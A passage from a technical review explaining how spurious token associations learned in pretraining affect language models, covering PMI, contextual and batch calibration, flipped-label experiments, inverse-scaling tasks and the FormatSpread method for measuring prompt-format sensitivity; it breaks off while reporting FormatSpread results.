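# Spurious Token Associations from Web-Scale Pretraining and Few-Shot Generalisation in Language Models

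## What spurious token associations are and how models acquire them

A spurious token association is a learned link between pieces of text that helps a language model predict its training text but misleads it on some question a user cares about. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) cites an example from earlier work in which models name Toronto, rather than Ottawa, as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often alongside "Canada" in the training text. Researchers have proposed that such links explain why models' accuracy shifts when someone rearranges a prompt, why models confidently make false statements, and why they produce harmful text that nobody asked for. This explanation is plausible but easy to overuse, because one can blame almost any odd output on the training data without looking at the data.

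### Tokens, training and prompts

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of mostly web text. Wollowski's (2025) lecture slides, *Large Language Models*, describe a typical source of this text called Common Crawl, a non-profit's series of web snapshots, each with billions of pages. One filtered version, C4, holds 156 billion tokens of English. Its filters remove duplicates, computer code and sentences with words from a blocklist, but they do not control which of the remaining words appear together.

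A model at this point is called a base model. Developers then usually apply post-training, further training that turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. A finished assistant's habits are harder to study because they could come from either stage.

One way to get a base model to do a task is a few-shot prompt, which shows a few solved examples before the case to be solved:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.
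Review: The soup was cold. Sentiment: Negative
Review: A lovely evening. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The waiter forgot us twice. Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. Two examples follow, in an order the prompt's writer chose, and "Negative" and "Positive" are the label words, which stand for the classes. The colons, capitals and line breaks make up the prompt format. A person would do the task equally well with the examples swapped or with dashes in place of colons. The model, however, computes what follows the last "Sentiment:" from all of these tokens, and changing the format alone can change its accuracy. Researchers measure that effect as the spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy on one task across equivalent formats.

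### Why prediction rewards co-occurrence

At each position in the training text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training algorithm then calculates a penalty, called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average penalty. *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024) explains that, given enough passages that begin the same way and continue differently, the model learns the distribution of the continuations.

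That penalty does not depend on why one token tends to follow another. Learning any recurring pattern lowers it, whether the pattern comes from a causal connection, a coincidence, a journalistic habit or a paragraph that a thousand sites have copied. The model acquires an association, which is a learned tendency for some tokens in the input to raise the probability of others in the output.

The raw material is co-occurrence, the appearance of two terms in the same document or within a fixed number of words. Counting it is not quite enough, because common words co-occur with everything. Pointwise mutual information corrects for that by comparing how often y appears given x with how often y appears at all:

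PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y|x) / P(y) ]

Pointwise mutual information is zero when two terms are independent, positive when they appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they do so less often. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) brought the measure to the study of word association.

In a toy training set of 10,000 short biographies, 1,000 describe people whose surnames end in -ov, and 800 of those contain the words "born in Russia". Across the whole set, 1,500 biographies contain those words. So P(Russia | -ov) is 0.80, P(Russia) is 0.15, and the ratio is about 5.3, which gives a PMI of about 1.7 in natural logarithms. Calculating from birthplace to surname gives the same ratio (800/1,500 divided by 1,000/10,000). Because PMI is symmetric, it can't be used to distinguish a cause from an effect, or either one from a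 feature that merely occurs alongside them.

Suppose a model only has to predict whether a person was born in Russia or elsewhere. A model that ignores surnames and always gives Russia 15% has an average loss of about 1.55 on the -ov biographies. A model that has learned the association and gives Russia 80% has an average loss of about 0.50. Training therefore strongly favours the second model, which does predict this text better.

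Suppose a user asks where Anna Petrov was born, and she was born in Chicago. If the model has only her surname to go on, it gives Russia a probability of 80%. If it always prints the likelier answer, it will be wrong about all 200 people in the set with -ov surnames who were born outside Russia, including her. It will also be just as confident about those 200 as about the 800 it gets right. The result is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense.

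The 80% is a correct summary of the biographies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives two general results from the ordinary cross-entropy objective: a base model will be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies, and it will make some errors. Post-training may weaken that calibration, since it often optimises something else. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by considering groups. Training minimises average error, so a model will rely on an easily learned feature that tracks the right answer in most examples, and its errors will fall on the minority for whom the feature fails. In the toy case, the rule "-ov means Russia" is right 80% of the time overall but always wrong for the Petrovs of Chicago.

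### How far real models follow these statistics

Real models have far more to go on than surnames, so it is fair to ask how closely their behaviour resembles the toy's. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 states saved during the pretraining of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tried to predict the probability each model gave to a word from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context.

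These three accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model, when the fit peaked early in pretraining. Word frequency mattered most at first, then longer word sequences did. The fit later dropped, most in the largest models, but after the first training steps it never fell below half. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the longer sequences warranted.

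That is strong evidence that pretraining absorbs surface statistics, but it has two limits. Any good predictor of English will correlate with these quantities, because words in coherent text tend to be common, follow familiar sequences and suit their context. Counts from a different web corpus also fitted the models about as well as counts from their own training corpus. The result therefore links the models to the statistics of English web text in general, without tracing particular predictions to particular pages.

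Evidence also suggests that models outgrow simple co-occurrence. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used child-directed speech with separate tokens for things in the scene and for the words people spoke about them. It measured how much a scene token improved prediction of the matching spoken word, and compared that improvement with how often the two had co-occurred within 512 tokens. Early in training, the models exploited co-occurrence. Later, the improvement diverged from the co-occurrence counts, so a high count in the training text does not guarantee that the finished model still relies on the association.

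Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how a model behaves when it has learned only the co-occurrence. They took pretrained models and trained them further on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each phrased in ten ways. Then they compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is *not*". The first should be much higher if a model has learned the fact, but in these models the two barely differed.

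The models still answered every simple question correctly, but one of them, Llama 3 8B, scored only 38.8% on questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. Its score rose to 92.5% when the training passages conveyed the same facts indirectly, so that the capital's name no longer stood out as the one that usually appeared with the country's name.

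The corpus was small, synthetic and added after pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may succeed with common facts because it supplies many variations of each. Still, the result shows that a model can answer correctly from co-occurrence alone, so its correct answers are nearly as hard to interpret as its wrong ones.

### What makes an association spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or from some third factor. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which some factor carries information about both the feature and the label. In the surname case, the feature is the surname, the label is the birthplace, and the factor is where the family comes from. If the grandparents emigrate, their grandchild is born in a different country but has the same surname.

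Machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common meaning, in 126 papers, was a correlation that fails to carry over to new data. Papers also used the word for correlations that were irrelevant to the task (104 papers), socially or ethically harmful (80), or unlike human reasoning (53). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what the developer or user wanted.

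The link between the surname ending -ov and Russia is useful evidence when the question is what language a surname probably comes from. Russia is also a sensible guess for the birthplace of an unknown Petrov. The association becomes spurious when the task is to state where a particular person was born. The working definition therefore has to mention the task. A spurious association helps prediction on the training text but does not hold for the task or case at hand.

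This separates a spurious association from two other sources of error. One is a false statement in the training text, but the association can form even when all 10,000 biographies in the toy set are true. The other is a missing fact. If Anna Petrov's biography is absent, the model has nothing about her to recall, and the association leads it to answer confidently where a model without the association would have spread its probabilities more thinly. But even if her biography is present and mentions Chicago, the surname could still have more influence on the answer. In a training experiment, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a link of this sort between surnames and personal details, as described in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*.

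Some token associations that are called spurious are relevant to the answer. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, clarify the contrast with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, while the word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency because a reader needs it to judge the label but can't rely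 on it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's internal representations, performance fell significantly.

All of these definitions depend on a fixed label, which is a problem because pretraining has none. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out that in next-token prediction the label could be any word in the vocabulary, so there is no clean boundary between meaningful and spurious input. They therefore use classification tasks. A director's name, for example, is irrelevant to whether a review is positive but highly relevant to what the review's next sentence will mention.

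*Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) proposes getting round this without a label by keeping only the relations that stay stable across different kinds of text, such as encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles. That should catch the quirks of a single source, but probably not the surname, since people called Petrov presumably have Russian connections in both news and encyclopedias. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) instead counts a pattern as spurious if it correlates with correct answers in a task's training set without determining correctness. For example, a model might learn to end every sentence with "Amen" because the good examples did. This approach seems more workable, and Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the task. However, it requires someone to choose the task before calling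 any pattern spurious.

### Three links in a full demonstration

To show that a spurious association from pretraining caused a failure, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. The text link: the regularity is in the pretraining text.
2. The learning link: the model has learned it.
3. The output link: it changes the output in the case at hand.

In the Anna Petrov example, one can check the text link by counting biographies. Testing the learning link would need something like a made-up surname, perhaps "Drelkov", to see whether the ending alone raises the probability of "Russia". To test the output link, one could replace "Petrov" with "Miller", changing nothing else, and see whether the answer changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls this kind of check an invariance test, because the edit should not change the right answer.

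Any of the three can hold without the others. A model may have outgrown a regularity that is plainly there in the text, or it may have learned one that a single mention of Chicago in the prompt overrides. An answer may also change with the surname for reasons that owe nothing to pretraining, such as a habit from post-training. The main kinds of study differ in how much of the chain they reach:

- Studies that change the examples, answer words or format of a prompt test the output link, and only for whatever they changed.
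- Studies that count the training text establish the text link and compare it with accuracy, as *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) does with PMI for models of images and text, but they leave the learning link to inference.
- Studies that plant a correlation in training can test all three links, though in text the researchers wrote or altered themselves.
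- Studies that trace a single wrong answer to the words that triggered it test the learning and output links, and reach the text link only if someone then searches the training data.
- Studies that observe outputs, such as harmful continuations of harmless prompts, show the failure to be explained and test none of the links by themselves.
- Trials of remedies test the output link by weakening an association and checking whether the error goes away, and they bear on the text link too when the remedy is a change to the pretraining text.

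## Tests that vary the examples and answer words in a prompt

The easiest way to look for a spurious association is to edit the prompt without changing the model. Such experiments test the output link, and some also give clues about the pretraining text.

### The order of four examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind on GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Their main task was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label Positive or Negative. They drew ten sets of four solved examples, put each set into every possible order, and measured the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples, with their correct labels unchanged, could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of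 the day.

With two examples in the prompt, the model scored 88.5% when a Negative review of a Disney sequel came before a Positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

Adding examples did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples, and it could vary widely in larger versions of GPT-3 too. One example was sometimes worse than none. On DBPedia, where the model must pick one of 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The models are now six years old, but these results still matter because Zhao and colleagues then worked out why accuracy varied, and later research mostly builds on their explanation.

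### Three biases towards particular answers

They traced the swings to three biases, each of which makes some answers more likely whatever the input.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt's examples. With only one example, GPT-3 frequently repeated that example's class, which explains the drop on DBPedia. The bias also appeared on LAMA, a test of factual recall with prompts such as "Obama was born in". Given four examples, the model repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time.

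Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt and can outweigh the majority answer. After three Positive examples and one final Negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the reviews Negative. On LAMA, the model repeated the first and second example answers about 8 percentage points too often, the third 14.3 points too often and the fourth 16.1.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favour answers that are frequent in its pretraining text. GPT-3 tended to answer "America" when the right answer was a rarer name. On DBPedia, where all 14 classes are equally common, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, the frequency of the label word correlated with how often GPT-3 predicted it, with a coefficient of 0.67.

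Only common token bias points directly to pretraining. The other two biases depend on the prompt's contents. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) examined the mechanisms behind these two biases in two base models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, using the meaningless label words "foo" and "bar". They studied attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Disabling 12 heads, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

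On their account, these heads compare the new case with each example and copy labels from the similar ones. A label attached to more examples receives more attention in total, which produces majority label bias. They attribute recency bias to how the models encode position. Adjusting the heads reduced the two biases by only 22% and 17%, so the account is probably incomplete. The work still shows that a model can have both biases with label words whose meaning is irrelevant to the task. The model learned to copy in pretraining, but this is a general tendency to reuse nearby text and doesn't require web pages to have paired any particular words.

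The evidence for common token bias is limited. Zhao and colleagues did not have GPT-3's training text, so they took word frequencies from Google Ngrams, a database built from books. Counts from the training text would make a stronger test. The sample was small, at fourteen label words, and a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A preference for frequent words is also not in itself an association, because nothing in the input has to trigger it.

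### Correcting the bias

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, also tests their diagnosis. It begins by replacing the review with a content-free string, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should score this string as 50% Positive and 50% Negative. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 scored it 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. The method then divides each class's score for the actual review by that class's score for "N/A" and picks the class with the larger result.

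| Positive score for the review | Positive score ÷ 0.618 | Negative score ÷ 0.382 | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 | 1.05 | Positive | Negative |
| 65% | 1.05 | 0.92 | Positive | Positive |

After calibration, a review needs a Positive score above 61.8%, rather than 50%, to count as Positive. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs with no content, one of them an empty string. With four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on SST-2 rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, already scored 95.6% on SST-2 with eight examples, and calibration hardly changed its score.

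With two classes, dividing by a constant moves the cut-off between them but doesn't change how the model ranks the reviews from most to least positive. If accuracy jumps, GPT-3's ranking must already have been good, and its errors must have come from the bias. For one prompt, moving the cut-off to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%.

This reasoning identifies a bias but not its source, because the "N/A" score combines the effects of the examples, their order, the format and the label words. Results from prompts without examples narrow down the source, since those prompts contain no majority label or final label to copy. On AGNews, a test of sorting news stories by topic, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples. That gain must come from the label words or the text around them, and it is the part of the effect most likely to reflect pretraining.

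Using "N/A" as the input does not detect bias caused by the vocabulary of the texts to be classified. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J label tweets as "hate" or "neutral". The model favoured neither label when given random English words instead of a tweet, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given random words drawn from the tweets. This happened even though the words no longer formed sentences and the two classes were nearly balanced in the data.

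They call this domain-label bias, and give the example of a model that uses medical notes to classify patients as sick or healthy. Clinical vocabulary occurs mostly in text about illness, so the model tends to predict "sick" even when the patient is healthy. To measure the bias, they compare the probabilities a model gives each label after random English words and after random words from the task, then halve the sum of the absolute differences. If the random English words give an exactly even split, the tweets score (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1.

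This bias resembles a spurious token association more closely than any other that prompt experiments have uncovered, because particular words in the input trigger it. Fei and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, which is plausible, but they did not count anything in the training text to check. Some of the 95% may be legitimate, since words drawn from hateful tweets presumably include slurs.

Their correction, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with strings of random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. It averages the label probabilities over 20 such strings and divides the label probabilities for each real input by that average. On three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-3 with eight examples had a macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that gives every class equal weight) of 47.4 without calibration, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration.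 Increasing the model's size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters did not by itself improve results on tasks like these.

Contentless inputs also introduce a bias of their own when a task involves comparing two texts. If a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both read "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because the two match. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, observed this in Google's PaLM 2 and found that random words could fail on such tasks too.

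Batch calibration therefore uses real inputs. It averages the model's log-probability for each class over a batch of unlabelled cases, then subtracts that average from each case's score for that class. With one example in the prompt, it beat the earlier calibration methods on average across 13 tasks. If 90% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, however, the average partly reflects that fact, and subtracting it can remove correct signal as well as bias.

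Most of these methods also assume that each label is a single token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a further bias that depends on the length of the label, and corrects it by calibrating the label as a whole.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Calibration tries to subtract the bias. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of why a model would start with one. A web document usually keeps to one pattern. Biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out from the opening lines which pattern a document follows.

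A few-shot prompt exploits that ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likeliest pattern is name followed by nationality, so GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In the theory, the probability of an answer is an average over all the patterns, or tasks, that the model has learned:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

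The sum runs over the possible tasks (Xie and colleagues write it as an integral over "concepts"). The last term starts from a prior, which reflects how common each kind of text was in pretraining, and each example shifts it. On this view, the examples help the model select among things it has already learned and don't teach it anything new.

Suppose a user wants labels for whether a reviewer recommends a film. Suppose also that, in the pretraining text, labels after a passage about a film usually described the mood of the story, so that the prior odds are 20 to 1 against the intended task. Each example is a gloomy film that the reviewer loved, or a cheerful one that the reviewer hated, and is twice as probable under the intended task as under the rival. Then every example doubles the odds:

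| Examples | Odds (intended : rival) | Probability of the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 : 20 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 : 20 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 : 20 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 : 20 | 44% |
| 5 | 32 : 20 | 62% |

The user needs five correct examples to overcome prior odds of 20 to 1 against. If the pretraining text had made those odds 40 to 1, the user would have needed six. But if the examples are all cheerful films that the reviewer liked, they fit both tasks equally well, and even a thousand of them would leave the odds at 20 to 1 against.

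Xie and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, such a model reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five hidden patterns. These models learned from examples in the prompt, but models trained on text with only one pattern, or with random transitions between tokens, did not. The five-pattern models also failed on prompts built from patterns absent from their training text. Because the researchers wrote the training text, they could be sure how it affected the models' behaviour, at least for an artificial language with a vocabulary of 50 to 150 tokens.

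The simple version of the theory in the table does not explain Zhao and colleagues' result, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same odds. Yet the models trained on synthetic text were also sensitive to order, with accuracy differing by 10 to 40 points between arrangements of the same four examples. One possible reason is that prompts differ from ordinary documents. A real biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the transitions between examples add misleading evidence. The theory naturally accounts for biases towards common words and familiar pairings, but it would have to be extended to explain recency.

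### Random and flipped labels

If examples mostly help a model recognise a familiar task, wrong labels should do little harm as long as the prompt still looks like that task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets by giving each of the 16 examples in a prompt a random label. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two inference methods for each. Random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

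Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label themselves. So the examples were useful mainly because they showed what sort of text to expect and which answers were available. The models already had most of the information about which labels go with which texts, presumably from pretraining.

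Flipping every label is a stronger test than randomising them, because about half of random labels are correct in a two-class task. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, marking good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". They gave 16 examples per class and graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score.

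The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a post-trained OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance, and smaller models' accuracy hardly changed.

The Bayesian arithmetic helps to interpret the results from those smaller models. With two classes, there were 32 examples. If each had favoured the flipped task by even 2 to 1, together they would have multiplied its odds by more than 4 billion, enough to overcome a strong prior. Either the models extracted almost no evidence from the pairing of texts and labels, or the flipped task was practically absent from the tasks they had learned. The second possibility resembles the failure on unseen patterns in Xie and colleagues' synthetic text.

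Post-training also matters. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with added instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. Its accuracy never fell clearly below chance, even when every label was flipped. Because the two models share the same pretraining, instruction tuning must have strengthened the influence of the label words' ordinary meanings. Researchers therefore can't attribute an assistant's reliance on those meanings to pretraining alone.

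Wei and colleagues also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that the small models had relied on the meaning of the label words. Instruction tuning helped with these labels, and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6%.

Later work suggests that model size alone does not determine whether a model can learn flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made LLaMa and Falcon models significantly less accurate on the flipped task. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels at all, because the label words' existing meanings act as anchors. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than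 a billion parameters improved with flipped examples on tasks such as hate-speech detection, so the choice of task evidently matters too.

It is also unclear whether any of this counts as a failure. The link between "positive" and praise is useful in nearly all prompts and becomes spurious only when an experimenter redefines the word. Tests with flipped labels measure how strong a model's association is, but they provide little evidence of how often that association misleads ordinary users.

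### Patterns that the examples contain by accident

A pattern in a prompt's own examples can also mislead a model, even without any influence from web text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest case, from a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, the model has to decide whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. The prompt gives ten correctly labelled examples, in which all the good bets happened to win and all the bad bets happened to lose.

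In the test question, by contrast, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because it loses him $46.70 on average. A model that has learned the rule "winning means the decision was right" will give the wrong answer. Human annotators checked a sample of the questions and agreed with every label.

Small models scored at about chance. Larger models, starting at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, scored below chance because they had become able to use a pattern in the examples but used the wrong one. PaLM's accuracy recovered at its largest size, and GPT-4 did well.

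All ten examples fit both rules equally well, so the choice between them must have come from something else. One possible reason is that the outcome is easier to read off than the expected value. Another is pretraining, if people writing online tend to judge gambles by how they turned out. The contest results cannot separate these explanations. Adding an example of a bad bet that won would show how readily a model drops the wrong rule, but not where the rule came from.

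In Repetitive Algebra, a second task from the contest, recency bias grows with model size. The prompt gives nine examples with the answer 39, then a tenth with the answer 35, and the answer to the test question is 39 again. In several model families the larger models did worse, apparently because they copied the most recent answer, but GPT-4 was almost perfect.

Spurious patterns seem to mislead models less when nobody has chosen the examples to contain them. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) took prompt examples from datasets with known spurious patterns and tested models on questions where those patterns fail. LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca, lost much less accuracy from this than older models trained directly on the datasets. A pattern that is common across thousands of training examples may barely appear in a handful of them, whereas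 all ten examples in Hindsight Neglect fit its pattern by design.

### Whether the biases persist in newer models

Some of the biases have weakened. Weber and colleagues also tested LLaMA and Alpaca on 1,536 combinations of prompt choices, and the balance of labels among the examples had a small but consistent effect on accuracy. The wording of the instruction accompanying the test question had a much larger effect.

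*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the position of any material in a prompt, not just the order of examples, affects answers. It found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but almost none in models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the whole block of examples around the prompt in tests of ten open models. Putting the block at the start raised scores by up to 6 points, and small models were the most sensitive to its position. This effect is much smaller than the 39-point difference that reordering four examples could make in 2021, although the two experiments changed different things.

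Majority label bias also appears when one model judges whether to accept or reject another's answers. Developers now often use models this way, and they may give the judge a few graded examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when more of those examples were accepted than rejected, the judge accepted far more answers, while an equal surplus of rejected examples had little effect. The paper's explanation is that judges are already lenient, so extra accepted examples add to the leniency, while extra rejected ones only offset it.

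Balancing the examples does not fully solve the problem either. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examines diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Even with equal numbers of examples from each class, these models could give the same label whatever the question was.

Calibration has had mixed results in newer models, which matters because its early success was the main evidence that a simple bias caused the errors. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 tasks. They measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across classes by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio was about 0.4 with eight examples and hardly fell with more. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and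 it made the bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. The bias also appeared when the labels were interchangeable letters such as A, B and C, so the meaning of the label words cannot fully explain it.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) found a similar problem in *TriCalRAG*, where two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small, had to spot anomalies in computer logs. Half of the cases were anomalous, but with two fixed examples in the prompt, the models labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases anomalous in six of eight set-ups. Five of the eight were still this skewed after contextual calibration, and all six were after batch calibration.

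When Patel and colleagues replaced the fixed examples with the three past incidents most similar to each case, along with their correct labels, none of the eight set-ups was skewed. Calibration should have corrected a constant preference for one label word. The skew in these models probably also depended on the particular log, and a single correction for the whole prompt cannot remove skew that varies from log to log.

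## Tests that vary only the format of a prompt

Reordering a prompt's examples or renaming its answer words gives some reason for a model's response to change, but swapping a colon for a dash gives none. Tests that change only the format therefore give the cleanest evidence that models react to irrelevant features. These tests have also produced some of the largest accuracy swings in the field, and researchers disagree about how much of those swings comes from the models and how much from how the answers are scored.

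### How FormatSpread works

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, which estimates how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt format. It consists of a grammar that generates equivalent formats, a definition of spread, and a search for the best and worst formats.

The grammar builds formats from fields. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Further rules join fields with a line break, a comma or another spacer, and number the options in a list. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. The separators, spacers, capitalisation and numbering style may differ, but "Passage" can't become "Text", because a synonym might change the meaning.

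Extra restrictions exclude layouts that few people would write, such as one with line breaks inside its fields but none between them. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Sclar and colleagues also kept the choice and order of the solved examples fixed, so that example order couldn't affect the results.

These two formats are equivalent. The task is to read a short passage and name the type of stereotype it involves (gender, profession, race or religion).

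```
Format 1                 Format 2

passage:[text]           passage [text]
 answer:[text]            answer [text]

Accuracy: 4.3%           Accuracy: 82.6%
```

The scores are for LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from Meta, with one solved example in the prompt. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the model systematically preferred wrong answers in Format 1 rather than simply losing track of the task.

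As a formula, the spread is:

spread = max accuracy(format) − min accuracy(format)

Finding the best and worst formats is expensive, because each additional format means another run through the whole dataset. FormatSpread saves effort with Thompson sampling, a method for deciding which of many options to test next:

1. Draw a random sample of formats, and give each a probability curve (a Beta distribution) over its possible accuracies. Every curve starts centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
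2. Pick a random value from each curve, and select the format with the highest value.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new cases and update its curve.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the worst format by selecting the lowest value each time.

Suppose the original format scores 60%. Each curve then starts as Beta(7.5, 5), as if the format had already produced 7.5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If one format gets 16 of its first 20 cases right, its curve becomes Beta(23.5, 9), with a mean of 72%. If another gets only 8 right, its curve becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 48%. The first format will usually produce the higher value and so get more tests. But a format with few tests still has a wide curve, so it will sometimes produce the highest value and be tested again.

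With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points.

Searching for a better prompt format one small change at a time would probably work badly. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each a single change away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps in about a third of the chains, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order.

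### What FormatSpread found

In their main experiment, Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice. They tried ten random formats per task, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The median spread was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 set-up, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. Large spreads remained with bigger models, with five examples instead of one, and with an instruction-tuned Falcon.

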